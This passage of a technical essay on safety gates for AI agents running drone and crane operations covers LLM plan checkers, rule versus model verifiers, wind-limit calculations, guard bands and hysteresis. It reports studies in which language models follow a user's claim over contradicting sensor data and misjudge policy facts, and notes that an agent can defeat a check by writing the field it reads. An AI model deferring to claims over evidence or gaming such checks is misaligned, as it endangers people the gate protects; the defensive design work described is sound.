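A prediction can also be about something nobody can observe directly, such as where a missing person is. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell and colleagues, 2025) studies drones that search for missing people. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a hat, a language model decides whether it is relevant and which areas to search next. A separate program, the "cognition envelope", then compares the plan with a map of where the person is likely to be.

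The program scores each area by how easily the lost person could have reached it and how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract lost people. It then checks the proposed area's rank and compares its score with the highest score. If both the rank and the relative score are high enough, the program accepts the plan. If only one is, or if the values are borderline, it alerts a human. Otherwise, it rejects the plan. The thresholds are stricter when the probability on the map is concentrated in a few areas and looser when it is spread widely.

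The researchers ran 360 tests based on ten search scenarios:

| Location of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from it | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The program clearly responds to distance, but these figures are shares of verdicts, not error rates, so they don't show how many of the accepted plans would have led to the missing person. The program accepted more plans in both groups when it added the clue to its map before judging the plan, which makes sense if the clue is genuine. But it adds a clue only if the language model has rated it as relevant, so an error by the model can shift the map used to check the model's plan. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn of this kind of confirmation bias when the program and the model share data.

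### Model judgement

A language model can judge questions that have no formula, such as whether an inspection order covers a particular building or whether a photo shows people under a drone's flight path. It can read the order, look at the photo and return a verdict with a reason. It accepts almost any kind of evidence, and nobody has to write a rule for every case in advance. However, the verdict doesn't show how much weight the model gave to each piece of evidence.

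Yu and colleagues compared their compiled rules with a language model that read the whole conversation before each state-changing call. With a strong verifier model, task success did not differ significantly, at 47.2% for the model and 47.6% for the rules. The rules took about 3 microseconds per decision, while the model verifier needed one model call per decision, 347 in total over 250 simulations, and made the average simulation 74% longer.

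The result depended heavily on the choice of model. With a weaker local model, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of the tasks, compared with 32% with the rules. An operator who swaps the verifier for a cheaper one could lose much of the protection, even if nothing else in the system changes.

Strong models also make mistakes that simple code would not. In an audit of 160 calls, Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, for a second opinion on the verdicts of their hand-written rules. The model and the rules disagreed 77 times on the clauses that the rules covered. In 30 of those cases, the records showed that the model had a fact wrong. Four times, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. Another 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, and in three the rules were wrong.

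In the same audit, a model with the full policy flagged 14 more calls under clauses that the fixed rules did not cover, such as a change of destination.

### When a claim outweighs a sensor

A safety gate exists to give sensor readings priority over claims, so a model that prefers the claim defeats the gate's purpose. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested how four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters handled conflicts between sensor readings and claims. In the main experiment, a model received 14 numbers derived from an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measure movement and rotation. The numbers fitted one activity, such as walking, while the user claimed to be doing another, such as sitting. The model had to choose among four answers, and the correct one was always the one the sensor data supported.

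The researchers gave each of the four models 144 of these conflicts, 576 in total. No model followed the sensors in more than 1.6% of cases, and every model followed the user in at least 90%. The largest model did no better than the smallest. One model had received no training in following instructions or pleasing users, so eagerness to agree cannot fully explain the results.

The models seem to have had trouble using the sensor numbers at all. When two of them received only the sensor data, with no user contradicting it, they chose the right answer in 28.6% to 40.5% of cases across the whole benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing. Measurements inside the models also suggest this, since the numbers changed the models' internal state, but mostly in directions that had little effect on the choice of answer.

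The data format strongly affected whether the models followed the sensors or the user. With event logs from a smart home, which contain room names, the three smaller models followed the sensors in about 8% to 10% of cases and the largest in 37.5%. With health data such as "Resting HR: 95 bpm, baseline: 65 bpm", the models no longer generally favoured the user. Two followed the sensors in more than half of the cases and the user in 15% or fewer. The other two mostly chose an answer that neither the sensors nor the user supported. Clear labels therefore reduced deference to the user but did not make the models reliable.

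These comparisons also involve different tasks, and the health questions may have been easier. Zhang and colleagues therefore described the movement data in words and gave the descriptions to the same models. One model's accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 4.0% to 15.5%, while another's did not change.

A wind reading resembles the health data far more than the movement data. "Wind at the mast: 11 m/s" is one number with a name and a unit, and the trip value can be given next to it. To recognise walking from accelerometer features, a model has to combine many numbers such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801", none of which means much alone. The near-zero figures are therefore not evidence that a model would ignore a clearly labelled wind speed. The study also used generated sensor data and did not test the strongest commercial models. In Xia's power-grid tests, Claude models often, but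 not reliably, consulted independent meters without being told to.

Code, rather than a model, should compare the wind reading with the threshold, because code does this reliably whatever the user or the agent has said about the weather. If the gate needs a model for something else, it can give the model the result, "wind check failed", instead of the raw reading, and keep the refusal in force whatever the model outputs.

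### Choosing a verifier

Someone has to decide which conditions code can check and which need judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose important conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is important enough to disclose requires judgement. Using a language model to compare the dates wastes a model call. If the firm uses code to judge importance, the system may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice what it missed.

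A language model cannot take over the sorting. Rhodes asked four models to classify conditions from several sets of rules. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but often disagreed on conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance. On rules written for an AI agent, all four tended to make the dangerous error of assigning judgement questions to code, and did so for 29% to 71% of them. These percentages are approximate because another language model supplied the reference answers. However, a separate test with a human annotator found similar disagreement among the models.

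The same error could occur with the drone's rules. Code could check the rule "The area is clear of people" by reading a request field called "area_clear", but if the agent fills in that field, the check only confirms what the agent has claimed. Rhodes therefore accepts a coded check only if it reads fields that the agent cannot write and its result changes when those fields change. For a drone with a few dozen rules, a person can sort the rules once, before the first flight.

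| Question | Verifier | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the wind at the mast below the trip value? | Fixed rule | A recent, correct reading |
| Is the destination inside the geofence? | Fixed rule | Correct coordinates for the boundary |
| Will the battery last until landing in this wind? | Prediction | A model of power use, tested on real flights |
| Will opening this switch overload another line? | Prediction | Correct line ratings and connections |
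| Does the photo show people under the flight path? | Language model | A recent photo, and a person for doubtful cases |
| Does the order cover this building? | Language model | The original order, not the agent's summary |

When one request raises several of these questions, the gate can run the fixed rules first, because they take very little computation and may be enough to decide the request. A language model should not be able to reverse a refusal from these rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves, recommends that a mechanical rejection override a model's approval and never the reverse. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a more flexible version of this rule in an in-car assistant. The assistant's 25 fixed checks produce either binding or advisory findings, and a language model may dismiss only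 the advisory ones.

Under the strict arrangement, each extra verifier can turn an approval into a refusal but not the reverse, so it can prevent unsafe approvals but will usually add false refusals. If the fixed rules refuse 4% of safe flights and a language model refuses 5% of the safe flights that remain, the gate as a whole refuses 8.8% of safe flights.

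## From hazard to limit: where a wind-speed number comes from

The drone's wind check needs a limit before anyone can derive a trip value from it. That limit depends on the action, meaning which machine is carrying which load at what height. In a 7 m/s wind, for example, a crane may be able to lift a steel block safely but not a wall panel of the same weight. If a gate stores a single wind limit for a whole site, it will eventually apply that limit to an action that needs a lower one.

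### How hard the wind pushes

Wind pushes on a load or an aircraft with a force called drag:

F = ½ρv²C_dA

Here F is the force in newtons, ρ is the density of air (about 1.25 kg/m³), v is the wind speed in m/s and A is the area facing the wind in m². The drag coefficient, C_d, depends on the shape. *When the wind blows*, a training brochure from the crane maker Liebherr, gives 0.3 to 0.4 for a ball and 1.1 to 2.0 for a flat plate or a cube. Multiplying C_d by A gives the effective area.

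Because the formula squares the wind speed, force rises proportionally more than speed. On an effective area of 40 m², a 10 m/s wind exerts 2,500 N and a 12 m/s wind exerts 3,600 N, so a 20% increase in speed raises the force by 44%. *The Effect of Wind on Mobile Cranes In-service*, a British guidance note from the Construction Plant-hire Association, gives the example of an 8 by 4 foot plywood sheet. The wind pushes on it with a force equal to the weight of 15 kg at 9 m/s and 38 kg at 14 m/s.

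When the load hangs from a crane, this force swings it downwind and pulls the tip of the boom with it. A crane's overload limiter checks the load and its distance from the crane against permitted values, but it cannot replace a wind check. FEM's *Safety Issues in Wind Turbine Installation and Transportation* (2017), a guideline from the European federation of crane makers, warns that the limiter does not detect wind from the side, so the display looks much as it would in calm air. Wind from the front makes the displayed load lower than the real one, so a gate that relied on this display could approve an overload.

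### Cranes and the size of the load

Crane makers publish capacity charts, which list the heaviest permitted load for each boom length and reach, along with the highest wind speed at which the chart applies. To calculate that speed, they must assume how much area the load presents to the wind. The European standard for mobile cranes, EN 13000, sets 1 m² per tonne and a drag coefficient of 1.2, for an effective area of 1.2 m² per tonne. The Construction Plant-hire Association puts the usual load area at 1 to 1.25 m² per tonne.

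Compact, heavy loads stay within this assumption, but light, large ones don't. According to FEM, the rotor of a wind turbine often has 5 to 10 times the standard area per tonne. For such loads, the makers lower the wind limit until the force on the load is no greater than the chart allows for:

v_allowed² × effective area = v_chart² × 1.2 × m

v_allowed = v_chart × √(1.2 × m ÷ effective area)

where m is the mass of the load in tonnes.

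Suppose an agent proposes to lift a 10-tonne panel with an effective area of 40 m². The chart it uses has a wind limit of 9.8 m/s and allows for 12 m² of effective area. Multiplying that limit by the square root of 12/40, which is 0.55, gives a limit of about 5.4 m/s for this lift. A 10-tonne steel block with an effective area below 12 m² keeps the limit of 9.8 m/s. In a 7 m/s wind, the gate should refuse the panel and approve the block.

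The makers' examples show similar reductions. In FEM's example, a load of 50 tonnes and 100 m² lowers the limit from 9 m/s to 7 m/s, and in Liebherr's, a load of 65 tonnes and 280 m² lowers it from 11.2 m/s to 5.9 m/s.

The correction can only lower the chart's limit. For a very compact load, the formula gives a higher speed, but FEM does not allow the crew to use it, because the wind also pushes on the boom regardless of the load. In code, the limit is therefore the smaller of the chart's figure and the calculated one.

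FEM also covers missing inputs. If the load's area is unknown, the planner multiplies the load's greatest height by its greatest length. If the drag coefficient can't be estimated, the planner uses 2.4, twice the standard value. Both substitutes lower the limit, which is safer, whereas replacing a missing battery reading with 100%, as the drone library did, is dangerous.

The reduced limit may be recorded only in the lift plan. FEM warns that the crane's computer does not contain it and gives no alarm when the wind exceeds it, so the operator has to watch the wind display. Liebherr's newer control system lets the operator enter the reduced value. A gate that fetched the limit from a crane without this feature would get 9.8 m/s for the panel instead of the reduced 5.4 m/s.

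A crane may have more than one wind limit even for the same load. Liebherr supplies several capacity charts for the same crane, each with its own maximum wind speed. An operator can switch to a chart for stronger wind if the load is still within that chart's capacity. The gate therefore needs the applicable chart as an input.

Published limits for cranes also differ according to the hazard they address:

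| Action | Highest wind speed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tower crane, design value | 20 m/s | Construction Plant-hire Association |
| Tower crane at work, UK recommendation | 16.5 m/s | Construction Plant-hire Association |
| Mobile crane at work, usual upper end | 14 m/s | Construction Plant-hire Association |
| Any crane lifting people in a basket | 7 m/s | Construction Plant-hire Association |

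In Australia, WorkSafe Queensland's *Luffing tower cranes* (2026) gives the same design value of 20 m/s for tower cranes but an accepted operating maximum of 15 m/s. The wind force at 20 m/s is 78% greater than at 15 m/s. The regulator's reasons for the lower figure include the difficulty of controlling loads in the wind and the danger they pose to workers on the ground, neither of which depends on the crane's strength.

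WorkSafe Queensland also warns that on a luffing crane, whose boom tilts up and down, wind from the front can blow a steeply raised boom over backwards. The risk is greatest when the hook is empty, so a gate that skipped the wind check for movements without a load would miss this hazard.

### Miller Park

On July 14, 1999, a crane known as "Big Blue" collapsed while lifting a 414-tonne section of the roof of Miller Park, a baseball stadium under construction in Milwaukee. The collapse killed three ironworkers in a basket hanging from another crane.

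A judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission considered the federal investigation's findings in *Secretary of Labor v. Lampson International, Ltd* (2002). Lampson had built the crane and supplied most of its crew. The crane's load chart set a wind limit of 20 mph (8.9 m/s), including gusts, and both sides agreed that this figure was for the crane without a load.

The crew had an anemometer about 175 feet up the boom. In the morning, the hoist operator reported steady winds of 16 to 20 mph. In the hour before the collapse, he reported gusts of 28 to 30 mph, which push about twice as hard as a 20 mph wind. The load was then about 300 feet up, where the wind was probably stronger.

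The judge upheld the charge that Lampson had operated the crane above its wind limit. He dismissed a separate charge that it had not considered the wind on the load itself, because the rule required only that users take wind into account. That requirement is too vague for a program to check. The operator had reported wind speeds to an experienced supervisor throughout the lift, and the judge inferred that the supervisor had taken them into account. The later settlement restored the charge, amended to say that Lampson "did not adequately consider" the wind on the load. Lampson dropped its challenge to the charge but admitted nothing for the purposes of private lawsuits.

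The jury in a lawsuit by the workers' widows heard evidence that nobody had calculated a safe wind speed for this lift or for the nine before it, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Patricia Wischer v. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries America, Inc* (2005). Mitsubishi was responsible for installing the roof, and its site manager had assumed that Lampson was allowing for the wind. The crane's lease stated that the 20 mph limit did not account for the effect of different loads. An expert for the widows calculated that the limit for this roof section should have been 11.5 mph (5.1 m/s).

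Mitsubishi disputed both the wind speed and the cause of the collapse, and pointed to alterations Lampson had made to the crane. The gap between the two limits matters whichever side was right about the cause. The morning's steady winds of 16 to 20 mph were within the chart's limit but well above the expert's. A gate using the chart's limit would have approved the lift that morning, and the load then stayed off the ground for almost eight hours.

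The square-root rule could not have corrected this chart, because it starts from a limit that already includes 1.2 m² of effective area per tonne, and Big Blue's limit included no load area. Crane Briefing's *Considerations when working in wind* (2016) quotes guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, that load charts generally do not account for wind speed. Before a gate applies the rule to a chart, someone has to confirm what the chart's wind figure covers.

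### What a drone's wind rating covers

A multirotor drone holds its position by tilting into the wind, so that part of its thrust cancels the drag. Once it reaches its maximum tilt, a stronger wind carries it away. The drone maker DJI limits the tilt of its Matrice 4D, an inspection drone that flies from a weatherproof dock, to 25 degrees in normal mode. The company rates the drone for winds of 12 m/s in flight and during take-off and landing, the same figure as for the drone in the running example.

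DJI's specification gives neither an averaging time for the 12 m/s rating nor a separate figure for gusts. Pilot Institute's *Weather Planning for Drone Pilots* (2025), a guide from a training company, explains that makers' ratings tend to describe steady wind and that experienced pilots allow about 30% for gusts. Treating the rating as a gust limit is therefore cautious, but an operator who applies it to the average wind has to allow for gusts separately.

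The rating can also change during a flight. DJI rates an older docked drone for 12 m/s in flight but 8 m/s for take-off and landing. For another model, DJI's *Matrice 30 Series User Manual* (2022) gives 15 m/s in flight and 12 m/s for take-off and landing. In a 10 m/s wind, the older drone could fly within its rating but not land within it. The gate therefore has to check the wind expected at landing against the landing limit before it allows take-off.

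Cranes have a similar problem. According to FEM, a crane that is lowering its boom may pass through positions in which the wind affects it more, so the crew must start lowering the boom before the wind reaches the limit for that manoeuvre.

A wind rating also doesn't show how long the battery will last, so a flight can pass the wind check and still need the battery prediction. DJI measured the Matrice 4D's maximum flight time of 54 minutes in a laboratory without wind. Buzzflyer, a retailer, lists up to 32 minutes in a 12 m/s wind, about 40% less, though the test conditions may have differed in other ways. Wind direction matters too. A drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air covers only 3 m/s over the ground against a 12 m/s headwind, so the last 600 m home take 200 seconds instead of 40.

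### What "wind speed" means

A wind-speed limit of 9 m/s and a reading of 6.2 m/s may not be comparable. Weather stations usually report the average over ten minutes at a height of 10 m. The limits in European crane charts refer to the gust speed at the highest point of the boom, which EN 13000 defines as the average over three seconds.

In an example from FEM, a weather station reports 6.2 m/s, the crane will lift to 50 m and the chart's limit is 9 m/s. A gate that compared the reported speed directly with the limit would approve the lift. FEM's conversion table gives a gust of 13 m/s at 50 m, so the lift must not go ahead. The table is coarse because it treats every wind in a Beaufort grade as if it were at the top of that grade. Liebherr's conversion factor of 1.653 for the same height gives about 10.2 m/s, which is still over the limit.

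Wind speed depends on location as well as height. Trees and buildings slow the wind near the ground, while water and runways barely slow it. FEM notes that weather-service figures are for terrain with scattered houses and hedges, so the wind at a more exposed site will be stronger than reported. Tall buildings can also funnel the wind. In Liebherr's example, a wind of 6 m/s in open terrain reaches 9 m/s or more in a street between high buildings.

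Each reading should therefore reach the gate with its averaging time, height and location, just as Yang's protocol attaches a unit to each number in a command. If the limit uses a different averaging time, height or location, the gate has to convert one of the values before comparing the two.

### From 12 m/s at the aircraft to 6.7 m/s at the mast

The inspection drone flies at 60 m, and the anemometer stands on a 10 m mast. Suppose the operator treats the drone's 12 m/s rating as a limit on gusts, and the mast reports a ten-minute average. Converting the rating to a limit on the mast reading takes one factor for height and one for gusts, both illustrative here.

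The first adjusts for height. A common approximation, the power law, multiplies the wind speed at 10 m by (height ÷ 10) raised to an exponent, here 0.14. For 60 m, this gives 6^0.14 = 1.285, which agrees with the 1.29 that the Construction Plant-hire Association lists for open countryside. The second is the gust factor, the ratio of the strongest three-second gust to the ten-minute average, here 1.4.

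equivalent average at the mast = 12 ÷ (1.285 × 1.4) = 6.7 m/s

When the ten-minute average at the mast is 6.7 m/s, gusts at the aircraft should reach about 12 m/s.

If the anemometer reports three-second gusts instead, the second factor is not needed and the equivalent reading is 12 ÷ 1.285 = 9.3 m/s. But if a programmer wrote 9.3 m/s into the rule and the mast sent ten-minute averages, a reading of 9 m/s would pass even though gusts at 60 m could reach about 16 m/s.

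The result also changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Equivalent ten-minute average at the mast |
|---|---|
| As above | 6.7 m/s |
| FEM's formula for gusts at height | 7.1 m/s |
| Stronger gusts, with a factor of 1.6 | 5.8 m/s |
| Rougher ground, with an exponent of 0.25 | 5.5 m/s |
| The 12 m/s rating is for average wind, not gusts | 9.3 m/s |
| A landing limit of 8 m/s for gusts at mast height | 5.7 m/s |

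FEM's figure is higher because its formula adds the gust allowance to the height factor instead of multiplying the two. At 60 m, this gives a factor of 1.285 + 0.4 = 1.685, which Liebherr also lists. Multiplying increases the gust allowance with height in proportion to the average wind, while adding keeps it the same at every height. The constant allowance fits Liebherr's observation that the wind blows more smoothly higher up. The lower figure of 6.7 m/s is more cautious, but FEM warns that gusts at the top of a boom can easily be twice the average wind at 10 m, or more. A factor of 2 would lower the result to 6.0 m/s.

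The last row shows that the landing limit can determine whether the drone may take off. The older docked drone has a landing limit of 8 m/s, so the gate would have to use a threshold of 5.7 m/s, even though the aircraft could withstand the wind at 60 m.

The calculation assumes open, fairly flat ground and a mast exposed to the same wind as the drone. It treats the wind as horizontal and describes it with a single speed. ISO's *Cranes* (2016), an international standard for calculating wind loads, simplifies wind similarly but includes an allowance for gusts. The timing of gusts can matter as well as their strength. The *Crane Final Report Draft* attributes the failure of three cranes in the Miami area to turbulent wind and suggests that the gusts matched the natural swaying rhythm of the cranes' arms.

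Turbulence is a particular concern for drones that inspect tall structures, because they fly through air that the structures have disturbed. *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (Abbas, Bobba, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) found that extreme turbulence and abrupt changes in wind speed or direction significantly degrade drones' flight performance, especially at low altitude in cities. No factor in the calculation covers these effects, so the operator would have to measure the wind close to the structure or keep the drone further away.

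The ten-minute average also doesn't show what the wind will do during the fifteen-minute flight. FEM tells crane crews to obtain a forecast for the whole lift, because a suspended load is often hard to put down quickly. A drone can usually land sooner, but a rising wind can still reach the limit before it lands. The trip value also has to be lower than 6.7 m/s to allow for anemometer error.

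## From limit to trip value: measurement error, the cost of refusing and repeated switching

A reading of 6.7 m/s at the mast corresponds to gusts of 12 m/s at the drone only if the anemometer and the conversion are both exactly right. If errors in either direction are equally likely, a reading of 6.7 m/s leaves a 50% chance that the wind at the drone is over the limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to deciding from a measurement whether something is within a limit, gives the same figure for any check that compares a reading directly with the limit. The trip value therefore has to be lower than 6.7 m/s, and the difference is called the guard band.

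CHIRP, a British programme that collects reports of safety incidents, describes a drone flight in which the pilot could not measure the wind at 400 feet and relied on a forecast that was only 3 mph (1.3 m/s) below the operator's limit. The drone drifted out of sight, could not fly home against the wind, and hit a house while landing itself. A restriction on the drone's tilt also contributed by keeping it from flying faster.

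### The width of the guard band

The width depends on how large the errors usually are. Engineers describe this with the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the possible errors. Suppose it is 0.3 m/s for the anemometer and 0.5 m/s for the conversion between the mast and the aircraft. If the two errors are independent, they will seldom both be large and in the same direction, so adding 0.3 and 0.5 would overstate the total. The usual method is to take the root of the sum of the squares:

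u = √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58 m/s

The trip value then follows from

trip value = limit − z × u

where z depends on the acceptable probability that the true value is over the limit. For errors that follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, OIML gives z = 1.64 for a probability of 5%. The trip value is 6.7 − 1.64 × 0.58, or about 5.7 m/s.

The 5% applies only to readings right at the trip value. Lower readings carry much less risk:

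| Reading at the mast | Probability that the wind is over the limit |
|---|---|
| 6.7 m/s | 50% |
| 6.2 m/s | 20% |
| 5.7 m/s | 4% |
| 5.2 m/s | 0.5% |
| 4.9 m/s | 0.1% |

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In OIML's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, so they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. This guard band lies above the limit because the police need strong evidence of speeding, whereas the gate requires strong evidence that the wind is under its limit. Both guard bands make one kind of error rarer and the other more common.

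### How nuclear plants list their errors

Nuclear engineers have the most thorough method for working out figures like the anemometer's 0.3 m/s. They call the trip value a "setpoint". ISA, the professional society for automation engineers, traces its setpoint standard to the mid-1970s, when plants were reporting large numbers of events in which the setpoint had not allowed enough for instrument drift (ISA, 2000). Some plants had even chosen a setpoint equal to the limit, according to the current version of the standard, *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (ISA, 2018). The US nuclear regulator accepts this version in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (NRC, 2021).

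Arnholt (2011), in *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report*, sets out the procedure for a small reactor that the company Babcock & Wilcox was designing:

1. Draw the whole measurement chain, from the sensor to the device that trips.
2. List the sources of error in each part, such as calibration, drift, temperature, humidity and power supply.
3. Separate random errors from biases, which always push the reading in the same direction.
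4. Combine the independent random errors by root sum of squares. If some errors share a cause, add those together first.
5. Add the biases in full.
6. Subtract the total from the limit, along with any extra margin.

For the anemometer, the list might look like this, with invented figures:

| Source of random error | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.20 m/s |
| Drift since the last calibration | 0.15 m/s |
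| Tilt and position on the mast | 0.15 m/s |
| Rounding in the data logger | 0.05 m/s |
| Combined by root sum of squares | 0.30 m/s |

The largest errors account for most of the total. Leaving out the rounding error would change the total by less than 0.01 m/s. Arnholt allows engineers to ignore any random error less than a tenth the size of another in the same device.

A bias has a much larger effect than a random error of the same size. If a worn bearing makes the anemometer read 0.2 m/s too low, the trip value has to fall by the full 0.2 m/s, to 5.5 m/s, because the bearing never makes the anemometer read too high. Treating the bias as one more random error would lower the trip value by only about 0.05 m/s. If the engineer knows the size of the bias, correcting the readings is better than lowering the trip value.

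Drift over several periods can also be either added or combined by root sum of squares. NRC describes a pressure sensor whose maker specifies drift of 0.25% per six months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. Adding the drift for the four six-month periods gives 1%, while root sum of squares gives 0.5%. Arnholt uses root sum of squares, assuming that drift is random. That assumption would be wrong for the worn bearing, which only gets slower.

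The nuclear standard also accounts for how much data supports each figure. Its "95/95" criterion requires 95% confidence that the bound covers 95% of errors. If the 0.58 m/s came from only ten comparisons between the mast and an instrument at 60 m, the true spread could be considerably larger. The multiplier from standard statistical tables then rises from 1.64 to 2.91, which lowers the trip value from 5.7 to 5.0 m/s.

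Plants then check whether the errors stay as small as the calculation assumed. At each calibration, technicians measure how far the setpoint has moved since the last one. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft of the current guide, treats an unexpectedly large change as a warning, even in the safe direction, because either the instrument or the calculation may be faulty.

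### The cost of refusing

Whether 5% is the right level of risk depends on how bad an unsafe approval is compared with a false refusal, not on the wind.

Let p be the probability that the wind is over the limit, given the reading. Approving the flight causes harm with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_harm. Refusing is a mistake only if the flight would have been safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_refuse. The gate should approve when the first cost is lower than the second:

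p × C_harm < (1 − p) × C_refuse

p < C_refuse ÷ (C_refuse + C_harm)

If harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the gate should approve only when p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The value of z for 0.1% is 3.09, so the trip value falls to 6.7 − 3.09 × 0.58, or about 4.9 m/s.

The formula can also be used to check an existing threshold. A 5% threshold is right only if harm is 19 times as bad as a refusal. That ratio seems far too low for a drone that could hit someone, but an operator who picks 95% because it is the customary confidence level accepts it without noticing.

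C_harm is the average cost of a flight in wind over the limit, including the majority that end without damage. If a crash would cost $1 million and one in ten of these flights ended in a crash, C_harm would be $100,000. If a false refusal costs $100 in lost working time, the ratio is 1,000. These figures are guesses, but the trip value isn't very sensitive to them. At a ratio of 10,000, the trip value would be about 4.5 m/s.

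The ratio can also differ between flights of the same drone. If the drone is searching for a missing person, a refusal might lead to that person's death. If harm were only ten times as bad as refusal, the trip value would be 5.9 m/s.

### What the bell curve leaves out

Lowering the trip value from 5.7 to 4.9 m/s cuts the calculated risk at the trip value from 5% to 0.1%. This calculation assumes normally distributed errors, but real instruments may produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts.

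Suppose the errors have the same standard deviation but heavier tails, as in a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. At the first trip value, the risk would be 3.3%, below the 5% that the normal distribution predicts. At the second, it would be 0.64%, more than six times the intended 0.1%. An operator who checked only the 5% level against past data would conclude that the calculation was cautious.

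Faults are a bigger problem. Suppose one in 200 low readings comes from an anemometer that ice has slowed, and the wind is over the limit in half of those cases. The chance that the wind is over the limit despite a low reading is then about 0.25%, even if the anemometer is otherwise accurate. Lowering the trip value further would hardly help, because an iced anemometer can read 2 m/s as easily as 4 m/s.

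The conversion can also be wrong in the same way on every flight. If the ground around the mast is rough, with the exponent of 0.25 considered earlier, the limit at the mast is 5.5 m/s instead of 6.7 m/s, and a trip value of 5.7 m/s would be too high. OIML's method assumes that the user has already corrected for all significant errors of this kind.

### Choosing a trip value from records

An operator with enough records can choose a trip value without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Each record needs the mast reading and the true wind at 60 m, which a ground-based laser instrument can measure without anyone flying the drone in dangerous wind. The operator then counts both kinds of error for each possible trip value. In this invented example, the wind was over the limit in 200 of 2,000 records:

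| Trip value | Unsafe approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 m/s | 44 of 200 (22%) | 54 of 1,800 (3%) |
| 5.7 m/s | 8 of 200 (4%) | 180 of 1,800 (10%) |
| 4.9 m/s | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 378 of 1,800 (21%) |
| 4.0 m/s | 0 of 200 (0%) | 720 of 1,800 (40%) |

Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and changing the trip value moves the gate along it. To lower both rates at once, the operator needs better evidence, such as readings from a more accurate anemometer.

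If an unsafe approval counts 1,000 times as much as a false refusal, the weighted total of errors is 1,378 with a trip value of 4.9 m/s and 720 with 4.0 m/s. That ranking depends on a single record, without which 4.9 m/s would have had the lower total.

The zero in the last row is also compatible with a true error rate above zero. If no error occurs in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1.5% for 200 cases. To show that the unsafe-approval rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 unsafe cases without an error. At ten unsafe cases a month, collecting them would take 25 years.

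The operator should choose the trip value on one set of records and measure its error rates on another. Otherwise, the value will partly fit chance patterns in the first set and look better than it is. Reddy and colleagues' test of the airline gates has this weakness. For wind, the two sets should come from different days, because readings from the same storm are nearly identical. If the operator adjusts the trip value after seeing the test result, the test set has influenced the choice, and a fair test needs new records.

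Conformal calibration is a way to get a guarantee from limited records without knowing the shape of the errors. In the version that suits a gate, the operator takes n past cases in which the wind was over the limit, sorts them by mast reading, and uses the k-th lowest reading as the trip value. The probability that the gate approves the next unsafe request is then at most

k ÷ (n + 1)

With 99 unsafe cases, setting the trip value at the fifth-lowest reading gives at most a 5% chance that the gate approves the next unsafe case, and setting it at the lowest gives at most 1%. This is because the next unsafe case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and a gate set at the kth-lowest reading approves it only if it takes one of the lowest k places.

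This argument requires the next case to be so similar to the past ones that their order would not matter, a condition called exchangeability. The argument fails if the records come from summer and the flight is in winter, or if someone has moved the mast. It also fails if an attacker controls the readings, and a wider guard band doesn't help then either.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If many operators each took their trip value from the lowest of 99 readings, their average unsafe-approval rate would be at most 1%, but about one in 20 would have a true rate above 3%. The rate can also vary with the weather, so a gate could meet the 1% limit overall and still approve far more than 1% of unsafe requests in thunderstorms. A guarantee of 0.1% needs at least 999 unsafe cases, so rare events remain a problem.

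### Readings that hover around the trip value

A single trip value works badly when the wind stays close to it. In the invented trace below, the mast sends an updated ten-minute average every minute. One gate uses only a trip value of 5.7 m/s. The other also blocks flights at 5.7 m/s but allows them again only after three consecutive readings below 5.2 m/s.

| Minute | Reading | One trip value | Separate restart value |
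|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 m/s | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | 5.8 m/s | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | 5.6 m/s | Allowed | Blocked |
| 3 | 5.7 m/s | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 | 5.5 m/s | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | 5.7 m/s | Blocked | Blocked |
| 6 | 5.4 m/s | Allowed | Blocked |
| 7 | 5.1 m/s | Allowed | Blocked |
| 8 | 5.3 m/s | Allowed | Blocked |
| 9 | 5.1 m/s | Allowed | Blocked |
| 10 | 5.0 m/s | Allowed | Blocked |
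| 11 | 4.9 m/s | Allowed | Allowed |

The first gate switches between allowing and refusing the action six times in six minutes, while the second switches twice. If the first gate's check governed a drone in the air, the drone would turn back three times.

Engineers call the gap between the stop and restart values hysteresis. Wind turbines use it too. UL Renewables' *Wind Turbine High Wind Hysteresis Settings* gives the example of a turbine that shuts down when the wind exceeds 25 m/s and restarts only when it drops to 22 m/s. For a safety gate, the restart value has to lie below the trip value. If an operator instead kept 5.7 m/s as the restart value and raised the stop value to 6.2 m/s, the verdicts would be equally steady, but the gate would lose half of its guard band.

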